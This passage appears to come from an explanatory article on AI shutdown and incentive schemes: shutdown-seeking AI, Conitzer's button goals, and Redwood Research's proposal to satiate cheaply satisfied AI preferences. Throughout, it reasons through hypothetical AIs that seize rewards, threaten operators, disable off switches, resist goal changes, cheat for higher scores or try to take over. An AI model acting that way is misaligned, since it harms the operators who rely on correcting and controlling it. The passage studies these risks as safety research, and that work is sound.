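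The result reverses if the AI trusts itself more than it trusts the operators. If it thinks it could seize the tokens with a 0.5 percent risk of losing any of them, defection is worth 0.995. Bostrom notes that the operators might change their minds, raise their standards, fail to recognise good work or become incapacitated, and that the AI would count all these risks against cooperation. The operators also need to be able to tell whether the AI's work is in their interest. *Reward button alignment* describes the tokens as only slightly better than a button on a wall.

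### Making shutdown the goal

With a stop code, designers offer the AI a reward and hope it will then be inactive. They could instead make being off the AI's goal. Premises 2 and 3 would then matter much less, because an AI that is off cannot check its success, guard its reward or break a tie between actions.

Whether a reward maximiser wants to be off can depend on where zero is on its reward scale. Suppose an AI gets no reward while off, and over the next ten steps it would get 0.8 per step for working or 0.3 for idling. Working is then worth 8, idling 3 and being off 0. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward the AI gets while it runs, working is worth −2 and idling −7, but being off is still worth 0. The AI still prefers working to idling, but it now prefers being off to both. Goldstein and Robinson cite *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and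 Hutter, 2016) for the link between consistently negative rewards and shutdown-seeking in idealised agents.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would make shutdown hard for the AI to reach and offer it in exchange for work. If the AI became capable enough to get past their controls, it would switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this goal is easier to define than human flourishing. For instance, shutdown could be defined as computing power falling below a certain level. They also argue that designers could train the goal by rewarding an AI each time it pressed a shutdown button.

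Goldstein and Robinson also expect an AI whose goal is to shut down to do less checking than one told to make 1,000 paperclips, which can check endlessly because it could falsely believe it has made them. Any agent that is thinking can be certain that it still exists, so an AI that wants to cease existing cannot mistakenly believe it has succeeded, and after it succeeds it no longer exists to have doubts. It might still worry beforehand that it would get no second chance if its attempt failed, and so disable anyone who could interfere. Goldstein and Robinson answer that attacking people would be less reliable than trying to shut down, since people could block the attack, and that people who noticed the attack could let the AI shut down.

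The main drawback is that the AI may find it easier to make people switch it off than to do its work. When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft of their paper on a forum, one commenter compared two AIs that threaten to blow up a building. The first demands \$100 for a staple factory and risks being shut down instead. The second aims to be shut down, so that response achieves its goal. The commenter also worried that the second AI might carry out its threat, because more harm would make people more eager to stop it. Another participant advised people to comply at once with any plausible threat. That would limit the harm, but an AI that expected this response could make its threat immediately and never do any work.

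In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson wrote that successful manipulation would only cause the AI to shut down. In the published paper, they take the problem more seriously and describe a possible dilemma in which the AI is either unsafe or not useful. One of their remedies is a slow shutdown. If the AI misbehaves, operators reduce its computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone, but leave it slightly on. Suppose the AI values being off 1 percent less for each hour it has to wait. Ten hours of work followed by shutdown would be worth about 0.90 times as much to it as immediate shutdown, and a threat followed by a 100-hour shutdown about 0.37 times as much, so the AI would do the work.

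This remedy works only if operators can reduce the AI's computing power against its wishes, in which case they already have much of the control that a shutdown goal was supposed to make unnecessary. The draft's suggestion of separate buttons for a "happy" and a "sad" shutdown has the same weakness. Operators could threaten a disobedient AI with the sad shutdown, but that would give the AI the usual reason to disable an off switch.

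Goldstein and Robinson also say that firms might prefer a more dangerous AI that does more work to one that people keep having to switch off. Developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs only to test their methods, then deploy AIs with other goals, but the deployed AIs would not shut themselves down if they became dangerous. A shutdown-seeking AI might also resist having its goal changed, because the change would make it less likely to achieve its current goal.

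#### Pressing the button and being off

Being off is harder to define than it first appears. Conitzer compares three goals that designers might give an AI with a shutdown button.

| Goal | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Press the button | The AI finds a way to press it without shutting down |
| Be off | The AI shuts down in some other way, for example by blowing up the world |
| Press the button and thereby be off | The AI may still delay, or change the world first to make sure that its plan works |

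An AI with the first goal could disconnect the button and go on pressing it, which brings back the problems of a reward the AI can keep collecting. The third goal rules out the worst outcomes of the other two. But Conitzer also wants the AI to act quickly and change little else, and both conditions are hard to specify.

If the AI can be restarted, its behaviour may depend on what kind of shutdown it wants. If it wants to be off as often as possible, it might take control of both switches and turn itself off and on forever. If it wants to be off permanently, it might destroy every means of restarting it. Goldstein and Robinson warn that an AI that considered all its copies to be itself might try to destroy the world. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, it might first build defences against people who could make the shutdown permanent.

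A commenter on the draft asked what "off" would mean for a language model that runs as many separate instances. Each run of the network ends by itself after producing a single token, but the program around it can start another, and copies of the model may exist on other machines or in altered forms. Goldstein and Robinson suggested that for some agents, shutdown could mean storing no new memories. That would be easy to check on one system, but it would not cover a copy elsewhere with its own memory.

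Conitzer suggests two ways to combine the shutdown goal with useful work. Designers could give the AI a second objective to pursue if it fails to shut down, or promise to shut it down if it does a reasonable job. With the first approach, an AI previously trained to complete every objective might postpone its shutdown until it had finished the second one, perhaps by making major changes to the world. With either approach, the AI might waste time looking for ways to turn itself off. Conitzer thinks designers could make it optimal for the AI to give up after a short while, but a company might remove the shutdown goal to save even that time.

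An AI that used evidential decision theory would treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If it wanted to be off, it might help other AIs shut down before shutting itself down, because helping them would be evidence that they would help it. Designers might be able to prevent this by specifying the AI's goal as shutdown without help from other AIs.

The objection to hackable rewards also applies here. If an AI shuts itself down, its developers may turn it back on and make the next shutdown harder. Conitzer sketches a proof that the method would keep people from ever creating a dangerous AI, but the proof assumes that developers stop building stronger systems after the first one shuts itself down. He also describes a case in which the AI works well for so long that people come to depend on it before it finds a way to turn itself off.

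### Paying most of the reward in advance

The workshop AI threatens the owner because he is withholding something it wants. If he gave it most of the reward from the start, it would have much less to gain by threatening him. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) develops this idea for AIs whose training has left them with unintended desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for high scores from a grader. It compares these desires to hunger, which is compatible with being a good person but may lead people to steal if they cannot get food honestly.

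In the workshop, the owner could give the AI 990 of the possible 1,000 units of reward as long as he did not catch it undermining his control, and up to 10 more for good work. A threat with a 2 percent chance of bringing the full 1,000 would still have an expected value of 20, but the AI would now lose at least 990 by making it, so it would need a chance of success above 99 percent to gain from the threat. The reward for good work is still up to 10 units, so in theory the AI has as much reason to fill the order as before.

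This calculation assumes that the AI trusts the owner. If it is only 90 percent sure that he will keep providing the reward, the 990 is worth 891 to it, and a threat becomes attractive at about an 89 percent chance of success. Redwood Research gives the general condition: an AI whose only unintended desires take few resources to satisfy should not try to take over unless its chance of success is higher than the guaranteed share of its reward times its confidence that developers will provide it.

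Developers can adopt the scheme only if they know what the AI wants. Redwood Research proposes offering the AI real choices between a guaranteed payment and a 99 percent chance of whatever inexpensive outcome it wants most. Developers raise the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent, then use that payment in deployment. If the AI wants a training update based on a high reward, developers could compute the update without applying it to the model that people use. This would satisfy an AI that does not care which copy gets the update, but not one that wants influence over its deployed successor.

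However, an AI may not reveal its desires if it expects developers to disapprove of them or doubts that the offers are real. In two short trials, the proposal's author explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and offered it charitable donations, among other things. The model generally denied having hidden preferences, but two short trials cannot show whether the denials were accurate.

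Satisfying an AI's easily met desires could also make it more dangerous. Redwood Research gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90 percent easily met desires and 10 percent ambition for long-term power. Once those desires are met, nearly all its remaining motivation is ambition. It would still fear getting caught and losing its rewards, so it would be more cautious than an AI that had only ever wanted power. Redwood Research therefore advises developers to look for ambitious motives before they satisfy the others, but admits that ambitious motives are harder to find.

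People who commented on the proposal disagreed most about whether a satisfied AI would still work hard. An agent that maximised reward exactly would pursue the last 10 units as carefully as the first 990. A trained system might not, because a desire for reward may be what keeps it trying after its code has repeatedly failed a test. Developers could train it to work harder under the new arrangement, but the training might also leave it unsatisfied with the old amounts of reward.

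Satisfying an AI could improve its results on work that people cannot easily check. If an AI is mostly helpful but sometimes cheats for a higher score, a guaranteed score removes its reason to cheat. Developers might then drop the bonus and rely on its other motives. *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, a related proposal from Redwood Research, suggests training an AI so that any tendency to cheat comes from a harmless desire for reward, which developers can satisfy when they use it.

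The workshop AI never reaches its maximum under this scheme and keeps working. Redwood Research expects the approach to help most with AIs that cannot yet overpower their developers, and does not expect it to hold back an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. Turchin meant his stop code as a last resort, but by the time operators need it, the AI may be able to take almost anything they could offer.
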